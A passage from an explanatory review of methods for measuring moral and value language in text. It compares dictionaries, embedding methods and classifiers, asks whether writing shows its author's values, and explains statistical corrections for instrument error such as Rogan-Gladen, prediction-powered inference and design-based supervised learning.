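In the 2016 presidential debates, for example, Hillary Clinton wanted the wealthy to pay their "fair share", and Donald Trump complained that many NATO countries were not paying theirs. Clinton's sentence had cosine similarities of 0.83 and 0.90 with two of her other sentences about tax, but only 0.47 and 0.54 with Trump's about NATO. MFD 2.0 lists "share" under care, so all of these sentences would also add to the care score.

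Kraft and Klemmensen conclude that the two sides attach different meanings to the same moral words. The example doesn't quite show that, because Clinton and Trump were talking about different subjects and could both have meant that everyone should pay what they owe. The researchers chose debates partly because the candidates have to answer the same questions, and in the debates the contexts differed only for care, again at the 10% level. They acknowledge that their method can't yet fully separate topic from meaning. Either way, politicians can use the same moral words equally often while asking for very different things.

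### Why the instruments disagree

Different ideas of what counts as moral seem to explain much of the disagreement. The MFD counts words that psychologists chose, the eMFD reflects what crowd workers highlighted in news, and MoralBERT predicts how coders would label a social media post. Chen and colleagues used a list of the words shared by the MFD, MFD 2.0 and eMFD. It has only 88 words, while the eMFD alone has 3,270, though the MFD's use of stems may make the overlap look smaller than it is. These differences are probably why the MFD agrees with its own extension but not with the eMFD.

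**Rare signals** explain disagreement better in short passages than in whole manifestos. Stecker and Hopp's manifestos average 1,187 sentences. At 20 words per sentence and the rate of authority words in the Unitarian sermons (0.46%), a typical manifesto would contain about 109 authority words. Chance variation would be around 10%, too small to erase a substantial difference between parties. The Greens' passage on the media in Rehbein and colleagues' study has only 223 words, so we would expect about one authority word, and one extra word such as "legal" could double the score.

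Averaging over long documents removes much of the random error but leaves the systematic error. If most parties mix moral appeals with policy details in similar proportions, their true averages will be close together. Differences in their scores may then come largely from each instrument's systematic errors, such as how a dictionary scores the word "legal". The instruments would probably agree better on a collection that mixed sermons with market reports. They might also agree better on single sentences, but Stecker and Hopp published correlations only for whole manifestos.

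Translation can't be the main cause of the disagreement in Stecker and Hopp's study, because all six instruments scored the same English text, but it could have affected some instruments more than others. The political dictionary matched German coders better when Rehbein and colleagues translated the manifestos into English than when they used its German word list on the originals. This suggests translating the texts can work better than translating the instrument. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) also takes a favourable view of translated texts.

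**Using instruments on texts they weren't designed for** probably contributes to the disagreement too. None of the six instruments was built for manifestos. In Rehbein and colleagues' study, the only dictionary designed for politics came closest to the coders, at least in English. The MFD, MFD 2.0 and eMFD gave similar patterns when the eMFD's developers compared three news outlets, but those outlets were chosen for their contrasting politics, which makes agreement easier.

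### What a low correlation proves

Near-zero correlations show that the instruments are not interchangeable. A researcher can't replace DDR with MoralBERT and expect the same ranking of parties or, in a review, pool studies that used different instruments as if they had measured the same thing.

They don't show that every instrument is wrong. Suppose there is a true amount of care language in each manifesto, and that two instruments make unrelated errors. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between them is then the product of their correlations with the truth:

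| Instrument A with the truth | Instrument B with the truth | A with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

A low correlation between two instruments can mean that both are weak or that one is excellent and the other poor, but they can't both be excellent. If several instruments have no correlation with each other, the squares of their correlations with the truth can add up to at most 1. Five equally good instruments could therefore each have a correlation with the truth of at most about 0.45. If one of the five reached 0.9, the other four could average no more than about 0.22.

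This calculation assumes that all the instruments are meant to measure the same quantity. If one measures how often a party uses explicit moral words and another measures how closely its policies resemble questionnaire items, both could be accurate and still disagree, so it would be a mistake to call both results "care".

High agreement doesn't prove accuracy either. The MFD and MFD 2.0 share many words, so they can agree by making the same mistakes.

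Stecker and Hopp suggest choosing between instruments by how well they predict outcomes such as persuasion, voter turnout and online sharing. This would identify useful predictors, but not necessarily good measures of moral foundations. The eMFD's sanctity score, for example, predicted sharing well even though many of the words it was based on had little to do with sanctity.

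## Whether a text shows its writer's own values

A tool that scored every text correctly still might not reveal what the writers value. Many researchers want to know this, but few of the papers that Reinig and colleagues surveyed recorded whose values a text expressed.

### Mentioning, endorsing and holding

Writers can mention a value without endorsing it, or endorse one they don't hold. They also hold values they never write about. The examples in the table are invented.

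| Text | Value | Mentions it | Endorses it | Writer holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A news report: "The minister said young people had lost all respect for authority" | authority | yes | no | unknown |
| An atheist's leaflet for churchgoers: "Protecting God's creation is a sacred duty" | sanctity | yes | yes | no |
| A devoted nurse's posts about football | care | no | no | yes |

Word counts and most vector methods detect only mentions of values. A classifier or language model that uses context may be able to tell that the authority mentioned in the news report is the minister's concern. But nothing in the leaflet shows that its writer is an atheist, so no method could discover this from it alone. Evidence of the values people hold has to come from outside the text.

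Writers also adjust to their audience. Dolan (2025), in *Moral tone of right-wing Redditors varies by context*, reports on a study in which right-leaning Reddit users moralised their political views more when among allies, while left-leaning users changed less. A right-leaning user's score would therefore depend on which forums a researcher collected. US parties also used more moral language in Congress when they were in the minority, though their members' values probably don't change that much with each election.

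The absence of a value from someone's writing is also weak evidence that they don't hold it. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* found moral language in only 2.2% of 111,886 Facebook updates. If moral updates were spread at random, people with 40 updates would average about 0.9 moral ones, and 41% of them would have none.

### Comparing people's writing with their answers

Researchers can test whether text scores reflect writers' values by comparing the scores with the writers' answers to a values questionnaire. The comparison should be easiest when people write about their values directly.

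In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) had 767 online workers write such an essay for at least six minutes and complete the Schwartz Value Survey, in which people rate 57 items as guiding principles in their lives. A program grouped words that often occurred together in the essays into 16 themes, such as religion, honesty and work. A person's score for a theme was the percentage of their words that belonged to it.

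Some of the links between themes and values made sense, such as people who wrote more about religion scoring higher on tradition and lower on self-direction. But most of the correlations were below 0.1, including all of those for the work theme, even with achievement. Boyd and colleagues had expected two measures of people's values to agree much more closely. They found even fewer links in the status updates of 1,260 Facebook users who had taken the same survey.

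They illustrate the mismatch with one participant, whose survey scores showed no particularly strong values but whose essay contained over four times the average share of work words. They take this as a sign that the essay revealed something the survey missed. However, the essay has only 84 words, and only four of them were counted as work words. Two are "work" and "hard", but the other two are both "best", in "try my best" and "hoping for the best".

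Ordinary posts provide more text, but less of it is about values. *Understanding Individuals' Personal Values from Social Media Word Use* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2014) studied 799 Reddit users who had written an average of over 20,000 words each. The users answered a 21-item Schwartz questionnaire, and the researchers combined Schwartz's ten values into five broader ones. They then counted words in LIWC's general categories, such as family, work and swearing.

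No single word category correlated above 0.2 with any of the five values. For example, people who scored high on conservation wrote only slightly more about family and swore only slightly less. When the researchers combined the categories in a regression, its predictions correlated at 0.35 to 0.41 with the questionnaire scores.

Those correlations are probably too high. The researchers mention testing on held-out people only for a separate set of classifiers, so they seem to have fitted and tested the regression on the same people. With about 50 word categories and 799 people, even random numbers would explain around 6% of the variance. The classifiers, which had to identify people in the upper half for each value, reached an AUC of only 0.56 to 0.61. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the expected AUC for this task is:

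AUC = 1/2 + (2/π) × arcsin(r / √2)

A correlation of 0.40 would give an AUC of 0.68. The reported AUCs correspond to correlations of only about 0.13 to 0.24, although some of the drop could come from reducing the questionnaire scores to two categories.

### Moral words predict less than general language

In *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language*, Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2021) ran a larger study and tested each method on people whose data had not been used to fit it. They collected 107,798 Facebook updates from 2,691 people, about 1,158 words per person, along with answers to the 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The table gives the percentage of variance in the questionnaire scores that each method explained. The last row gives BERT's results as correlations, calculated by taking square roots.

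| Method | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, MFD | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Word counts, MFD 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 10.0 |
| DDR with MFD 2.0 words | 3.0 | −0.3 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 10.1 |
| Word counts, all LIWC categories | 4.0 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 13.7 | 16.8 |
| BERT vectors | 8.8 | 3.2 | 11.7 | 18.8 | 20.9 |
| *Correlation for BERT* | *0.30* | *0.18* | *0.34* | *0.43* | *0.46* |

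(The negative figure means that the predictions were slightly worse than guessing the average for everyone.)

Kennedy and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had assumed that people who use moral language have the matching moral concerns. They found that the link exists but is weak. Counts of the original dictionary's words explained at most 2.2% of the variance in any concern, and DDR with the same words explained at most 8.2%.

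BERT did much better. The researchers averaged its vectors over everything a person had posted and trained a regression to predict the person's questionnaire scores from the average. The regression could use any feature of the writing that went with a high purity score, including signs of the writer's religion, age or politics, so it can predict that someone cares about purity from posts that never appeal to it. The method is useful for profiling writers but of little use for detecting which values a particular post expresses.

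Fairness had the weakest link with language under every method. This may not hold everywhere. *Appraisal of the Fairness Moral Foundation Predicts the Language Use*, a study of Japanese Twitter users, found that people's fairness scores predicted their language about moral issues.

The subject of the text also matters. In 2023, researchers in France tried to predict ten Schwartz values from short reviews of perfume, shampoo and similar products. They collected 8,502 reviews from 1,932 Americans and 7,895 from 1,915 French people, all of whom had answered a 21-item Schwartz questionnaire. A value counted as important to someone if they rated it above their own average. BERT had an F1 of 0.93 for self-direction among the Americans, but only because it predicted "important" for everyone, which was correct in 86% of the test cases.

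The team reported more promising results from a simpler neural network, which beat random guessing on achievement, stimulation, tradition and conformity in the American reviews. But answering "important" for everyone would have done about as well on stimulation and conformity, and better on achievement and tradition. For achievement, which was important to 32% of the Americans, that strategy gives an F1 of 0.49, compared with the network's 0.43. Unsurprisingly, a 45-word shampoo review reveals little about whether its writer values tradition.

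None of these teams used a large language model. A newer model might well find more in the same posts, but it would still have little evidence when people seldom write about their values.

### What a correlation of 0.3 permits

BERT's correlation of 0.30 for care is a typical result for the better methods. The share of variance that it leaves unexplained is:

1 − r² = 1 − 0.3² = 0.91

The scores predicted from people's text therefore account for 9% of the variance in their questionnaire scores. If someone's predicted score is one standard deviation above average, the best guess is that their questionnaire score is 0.3 standard deviations above average, but 95% of such people would score between 1.6 standard deviations below average and 2.2 above it.

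Sorting people into two halves works little better. If both scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that someone in the upper half on the text score is also in the upper half on the questionnaire is:

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π = 0.60

Even with the correlation of 0.46 for purity, the score would be right only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Nobody should use such a score to decide that a particular job applicant or politician doesn't care about others.

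Chen and colleagues also conclude that word use can't accurately classify individuals, but they suggest using it to rank people, for example to find volunteers who value helping others. They expect most people at the top of the ranking to be above average on the value being measured. That is probably right, but their classifier for self-transcendence had an AUC of 0.60, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. With a correlation that weak, roughly a third of the top-ranked tenth would still be below average. This may be acceptable for inviting volunteers, because a mistaken invitation does little harm.

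Text scores are more promising for comparing large groups, because random errors average out. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people differ by half a standard deviation in how much they value care. With a correlation of 0.3, their average text scores should differ by about 0.15 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.045. A researcher would almost certainly detect that difference.

As with the sermons, this works only if the text score relates to the value in the same way in both groups. Nurses probably write more about suffering than software engineers do because they see more of it at work, so the difference doesn't show that they value care more. A correlation among individuals in one sample doesn't rule out this error when comparing groups.

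### Whether the questionnaire is the right standard

Weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean the text score is wrong, because questionnaires also record only what people report about themselves. Boyd and colleagues object that questionnaires make people rate values researchers have chosen, when many would describe their own values as working hard or being a good mother. People can also misjudge themselves. According to PsyPost's *Everyday talk contains less moral content than assumed, study finds*, participants estimated that 21.5% of everyday talk is moral, but the figure in recordings was 3.9%. The study tested estimates of conversation rather than values, but it shows how far self-reports can be from what people do.

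Questionnaire scores also contain random error, which lowers any correlation with them. A standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, estimated from how consistently people answer related items. In the study by Kennedy and colleagues, reliability was lowest for fairness (0.64) and highest for purity (0.87), which may partly explain why purity was easier to predict. But the correction raises BERT's correlation only from 0.18 to 0.22 for fairness and from 0.46 to 0.49 for purity, so random error in the questionnaire explains little of the disagreement. It could matter more in the Reddit study, where reliability for the ten separate values ranged from 0.27 to 0.78.

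Behaviour could help decide which measure is better. Boyd and colleagues had the same 767 people write a second essay about everything they did in the past week, and sorted the words into 27 themes, such as chores, gaming and family care. The themes from the values essays were linked to 14 of these, and the Schwartz survey to only six. The researchers conclude that people's own words predict everyday behaviour better than the survey does.

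The comparison favoured the essays, though, because the team also measured behaviour from an essay by the same person. "Child" is a typical word of both a value theme and a behaviour theme, so parents who mention their children in both essays create a link between the two. The team removed shared words in its Facebook analysis, and text again did better than the survey, but the values and the behaviour both came from the same status updates. Someone who posts mainly about church will score high on both religious values and religious activity. The participants' answers to a separate questionnaire about recent behaviour did closely match their essays, which suggests that the essays were reasonable reports, but those answers were also self-reports.

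A fairer test would use behaviour that researchers record independently, such as donations, volunteering or purchases. They could then check whether the text score or the questionnaire predicts that behaviour better, and whether adding the text score to the questionnaire improves the prediction. They could also use ratings by friends or relatives as an outside standard.

Researchers could also score the same person's writing from different months and for different audiences. If the scores for care vary widely, they probably reflect the topic or the audience more than a lasting value. Stable scores would be better evidence of a lasting value but not proof, since a crime reporter may write about harm every week for years because the job requires it.

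## Checking an instrument on your own texts and correcting its errors

A published F1 score describes how an instrument did on somebody else's texts, judged by somebody else's coders. The same instrument may do worse on new texts. Reinig and colleagues count missing validation among the field's main problems. Researchers therefore need to measure an instrument's errors again on a sample of their own texts, which they can also use to correct their results. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

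1. Write down the claim, including the unit of text, the value and the groups to compare.
2. Choose the instrument, its threshold and, for a language model, the exact version and prompt.
3. Draw a random sample of the study's texts from each group.
4. Have at least two people label the sample without seeing the instrument's scores.
5. Calculate precision, recall and specificity for each value in each group. Specificity is the share of texts *without* the value that the instrument correctly leaves unflagged.
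6. Correct the results, then repeat the main analysis with a second instrument.

### Settling the claim and the settings first

"Conservative parties care more about security" is too vague to test. A better version would be "A larger share of sentences express societal security in conservative manifestos than in social democratic ones".

Settings matter because researchers can try different ones until they get the result they want. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models redo 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from the largest models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and labels from small models for about half. Where no effect existed, a dishonest researcher could have found a significant one for 94% of the hypotheses by choosing among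 the models and a few paraphrased prompts.

Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried. Researchers still need to try out prompts and thresholds, but they should do so on labelled texts outside the validation sample.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

The sample has to be random. If researchers pick texts that look relevant, they get too many clear cases, and recall looks too high.

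Sentences from the same document tend to express the same values, so it's better to take a few sentences from many documents than many from a few. If a sample has *n* sentences, *m* from each document, and the labels of two sentences in the same document have a correlation of *r*, it is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent sentences. With 40 sentences from each of ten documents and a correlation of 0.05, 400 sentences are worth only about 136.

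The coders shouldn't see the scores, because knowing that a program flagged a text could influence their judgement. They need written guidelines and a rule for settling disagreements, and the study should report how often they agreed before settling them.

### How many texts a rare value needs

Recall depends only on the texts that express the value. If 5% do, a random sample of 400 contains about 20 of them. Suppose the instrument finds 12 of the 20, a recall of 0.6. The standard error is

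√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) = 0.11

so the 95% interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.81. The instrument might miss most of the texts or find four out of five. Narrowing the interval to ±0.10 takes about 92 texts with the value, or roughly 1,850 texts in total, and each group in the comparison needs its own sample of that size. For humility, which 0.24% of the ValuesML sentences express, it would take about 38,000 sentences, half of the whole collection. A study of very rare values may have to merge them into broader ones.

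A tempting shortcut is to label more of the texts that the instrument flagged. Suppose it flags 775 of 10,000 texts, and coders label 200 of those and 200 of the rest. They find the value in 77 of the flagged texts and in 4 of the others, which seems to give a recall of 77/81 = 0.95. But each flagged text in the sample stands for 3.9 texts, and each unflagged one for 46. The correct estimate is

(77 × 3.9) / (77 × 3.9 + 4 × 46) = 0.62

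The extra flagged texts make the precision estimate more exact, but the recall estimate still depends on only four missed texts. If the instrument produces graded scores, labeling extra texts just below the threshold would help more, because many of the misses are probably there. These extra texts also need weights.

### How errors shrink a real difference

Suppose an instrument has a recall of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95 in two groups of texts. In one group 5% of texts express care, and in the other 10% do.

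| True rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 × 5% = 3% | 0.05 × 95% = 4.75% | 7.75% |
| 10% | 0.6 × 10% = 6% | 0.05 × 90% = 4.5% | 10.5% |

The second group appeals to care twice as often as the first, but its measured rate is only 1.35 times as high. The difference shrinks from 5 percentage points to 2.75 because the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by (recall + specificity − 1), which is 0.55 at these error rates.

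The Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, reverses the calculation:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the first group this gives (0.0775 − 0.05) / 0.55 = 5%, and for the second (0.105 − 0.05) / 0.55 = 10%.

The formula is very sensitive to specificity when a value is rare. If the researcher had estimated specificity at 0.97 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate for the first group would have been 8.3%. If the measured rate is lower than the estimated false alarm rate, the formula gives a negative corrected rate.

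### Thresholds for counting

A threshold that gives the best F1 can give the wrong count. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, compared a classifier's counts of Schwartz's 19 values with expert labels for 14,569 ValuesML sentences. The classifier found 39% too few value mentions at a threshold of 0.5 and 28% too many at the threshold that maximised macro F1. F1 excludes sentences that a classifier correctly leaves unlabelled, so applying a label generously raises F1 when the value is rare.

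One way to correct a classifier's totals is to set each value's threshold so that the classifier assigns the value as often as experts did in a separate labelled sample. In one test, this brought the total for the whole collection to within 1% of the correct figure and left macro F1 unchanged. But it worked because the collection closely resembled the labelled sample. Totals for single languages were still off by 16.5% on average.

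### Errors that differ between groups

Now suppose the true rate is 10% and recall is 0.6 in both groups, but specificity is 0.95 in group A and 0.90 in group B. Group B might be a newspaper with a large crime section, where words such as "victim" and "protect" often appear without any appeal to care.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 10% |
| Measured rate | 10.5% | 15% |
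| Corrected with the average specificity (0.925) | 5.7% | 14.3% |
| Corrected with each group's own specificity | 10% | 10% |

The instrument shows a 4.5-point difference between two groups that do not differ, and correcting both groups with the same error rates nearly doubles this false difference. Someone who validated the instrument only on the two groups combined would miss the problem.

The same thing happened with real data. Among sentences without universalism–concern, Yeste and Rosso's classifier wrongly flagged 8.1% of those from manifestos but only 2.8% of those from news. The experts found the value 10.2 percentage points more often in manifestos than in news. A correction that used the same error rates for both kinds of text gave a difference of 30.4 points. Across all 19 values, corrections of this type inflated differences between manifestos and news by a factor of 2.6 to 3.9.

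Measuring the error rates separately removed the inflation on average, but the estimates were so uncertain that none of the nine significant differences remained significant. The Rogan-Gladen formula is therefore useful for seeing how errors could have affected a result, but it is often a poor way to produce the final estimate.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach is to correct the instrument's average error directly, without estimating recall and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for a rate or an average:

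estimate = machine average for unlabelled texts − (machine average − human average) for labelled texts

Suppose an instrument flags 15% of 10,000 unlabelled texts. In a random sample of 400 others, it flags 16%, while the coders find the value in 10.75%. The instrument therefore overstates the rate by 5.25 points, and subtracting this from 15% gives a corrected estimate of 9.75%. This is lower than the coders' 10.75% because the instrument flagged a slightly larger share of the sample than of the other texts.

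The method doesn't require an accurate instrument. Its basic form does require that the labelled texts are a random sample from the same population as the others and that nobody trained or tuned the instrument on them. For researchers who need the same labels for training, Zrnic's *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a version that trains several models and measures each one's errors on labelled texts left out of its training.

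But a weak instrument can make the estimate less certain than one based on the human labels alone. The table shows this for group B, with 400 human labels and 10,000 other texts. The margins come from formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

| Method | 95% margin around a rate of 10% |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±6.5 points |
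| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.6 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.7 points |

The last row is an improved version from *PPI++* (2023), which gives the machine labels less weight when they are less informative:

estimate = human average + λ × (machine average for unlabelled texts − machine average for labelled texts)

Setting λ = 0 gives the human average, and setting λ = 1 gives the original method. In this example the best λ is about 0.34, which gives 10.75 + 0.34 × (15 − 16) = 10.4%.

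Even so, the 10,000 machine labels help only about as much as 80 extra human ones, and ten million would hardly help more. A much better instrument, with a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99, would help as much as about 1,300 extra human labels. Current value detectors tend to be closer to the weak instrument, which has an F1 of 0.48. The winner of the 2024 ValuesML competition scored lower than that on 15 of the 19 values, though those values were also rarer.

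Chen, Lu and colleagues tested the methods on people's choices between two chatbots' answers, with language models as the imperfect judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. The 41 to 49 human labels in each comparison would by themselves give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the language models' judgements seem to have added nothing. Keeping a model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers may help, since *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that this choice affects how efficient such corrections are.

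Yeste and Rosso had more success with values. They applied the original method separately to each of the nine languages in their data, using the classifier's probabilities. With about 58 labelled documents per language, it detected 86% of the clear differences between languages, compared with 49% for plain counts and 74% for the human-labelled sample alone. With about 22 documents per language, it still beat plain counts on the clear differences, but with six it did worse. Part of the gain may come from reproducing the habits of each language's coding team.

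### Design-based supervised learning

Many studies need a regression, for example to test whether a party's ideology predicts its appeals to loyalty after accounting for the year. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning (DSL) for this purpose:

1. Choose texts for human labelling at random, with a known probability π for each text.
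2. Train a model to predict the human label from the machine label and other information, such as the source. Each prediction must come from a model that was not trained on that text.
3. For a text without a human label, use the prediction. For a text with one, calculate prediction + (human label − prediction) / π.
4. Run the regression on these corrected values.

If coders label 4% of the texts, then π = 0.04. A text with a prediction of 0.30 and a human label of 1 gets a corrected value of 0.30 + 0.70 / 0.04 = 17.8. The value is this large because the text also stands in for the 24 out of 25 similar texts that nobody checked. The corrected values are right on average, so you can use them in a regression but not to score or classify individual texts.

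The probability π can vary between texts, so researchers may label more of the flagged ones, but it must be known and above zero for every text. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) explains that the known sampling design protects the result however wrong the machine labels are. This protection doesn't cover a study that labels tweets from 2020 and applies the correction to tweets from 2026.

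Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 18 datasets. In one, a language model identified misinformation with 78% accuracy. Its estimate of how common misinformation was had a bias of 9 points, and its 95% intervals contained the correct figure in only 0.6% of trials. DSL with 100 human labels removed the bias, and its intervals contained the correct figure in 96% of trials. DSL's typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. In the tasks they show with model accuracy below 61%, DSL reduced the typical error by at most 0.2 points compared with human labels alone.

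*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared DSL with prediction-powered inference in regressions on four datasets. Both beat human labels alone on average, and DSL did best overall. But on one dataset, DSL did worse than human labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Both methods became unstable below about 200 human labels. Egami and colleagues managed with 100 in the misinformation test, but they were estimating a single rate, while these regressions had five coefficients.

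Corrections also make real effects harder to detect. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections brought false positives down to the expected level but raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. A non-significant corrected result is therefore weak evidence that there is no difference. Corrections are still worth using, because the narrow intervals from uncorrected labels overstate certainty.

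### When the human labels are uncertain too

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth, which is a doubtful assumption for values. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adapts DSL to studies where two coders label the sample and an expert decides some of the cases. The expert can review mostly disagreements, but every text in the sample, including those the coders agree on, must have a known chance of review. An expert who saw only disagreements would never find a mistake that both coders made. In tests on simulated data and Wikipedia comments, the method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels.

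The corrected result still shows only what the expert would have decided under the study's guidelines. If the guidelines define loyalty badly, the corrected result reflects that bad definition.

### Choosing a method

Some studies don't need an instrument. A thousand randomly chosen texts with human labels are enough to estimate a rate of 10% to within about 2 percentage points. Instruments are more useful for ranking texts or following many groups over time, or when they are accurate enough to replace a lot of human labelling.

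| Study | Sensible choice |
|---|---|
| A few hundred texts, or one overall rate | human labels only |
| Long texts or large groups, and every score must be traceable to words | dictionary |
| No labelled texts and no suitable dictionary, and the aim is to rank texts or find candidates for labelling | word vectors or questionnaire items |
| Thousands of labelled texts of the same kind | fine-tuned transformer |
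| An unfamiliar kind of text or a new list of values | prompted language model |

Every choice except human labels alone needs a validation sample, because a language model can give plausible labels but inaccurate counts. Gemma 2, the best prompted model in Yeste and Rosso's tests, overcounted value mentions by 61% to 86%. It also found more appeals to stimulation in news than in manifestos, while the experts found the opposite. Newer models may count better.

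For texts in other languages, a researcher can use a multilingual model or translate the texts into English. Stecker and Hopp warn that a successful test in Spanish doesn't validate the same method in Dutch, so each language needs its own sample. Coders should label the original texts rather than the translations, so that translation mistakes count as errors of the instrument and the correction can account for them.

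The second instrument should come from a different family, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. A dictionary is a good partner for a transformer or a language model. The researcher should choose both in advance and correct both with the same human labels. Both corrected results then estimate the rate the coders would have found if they had read every text. If the results still differ by more than their margins of error allow, the researcher should look for a mistake in the sampling or the calculations. Without human labels, the two results have no common standard, and the study should report both, even if they point in opposite directions.
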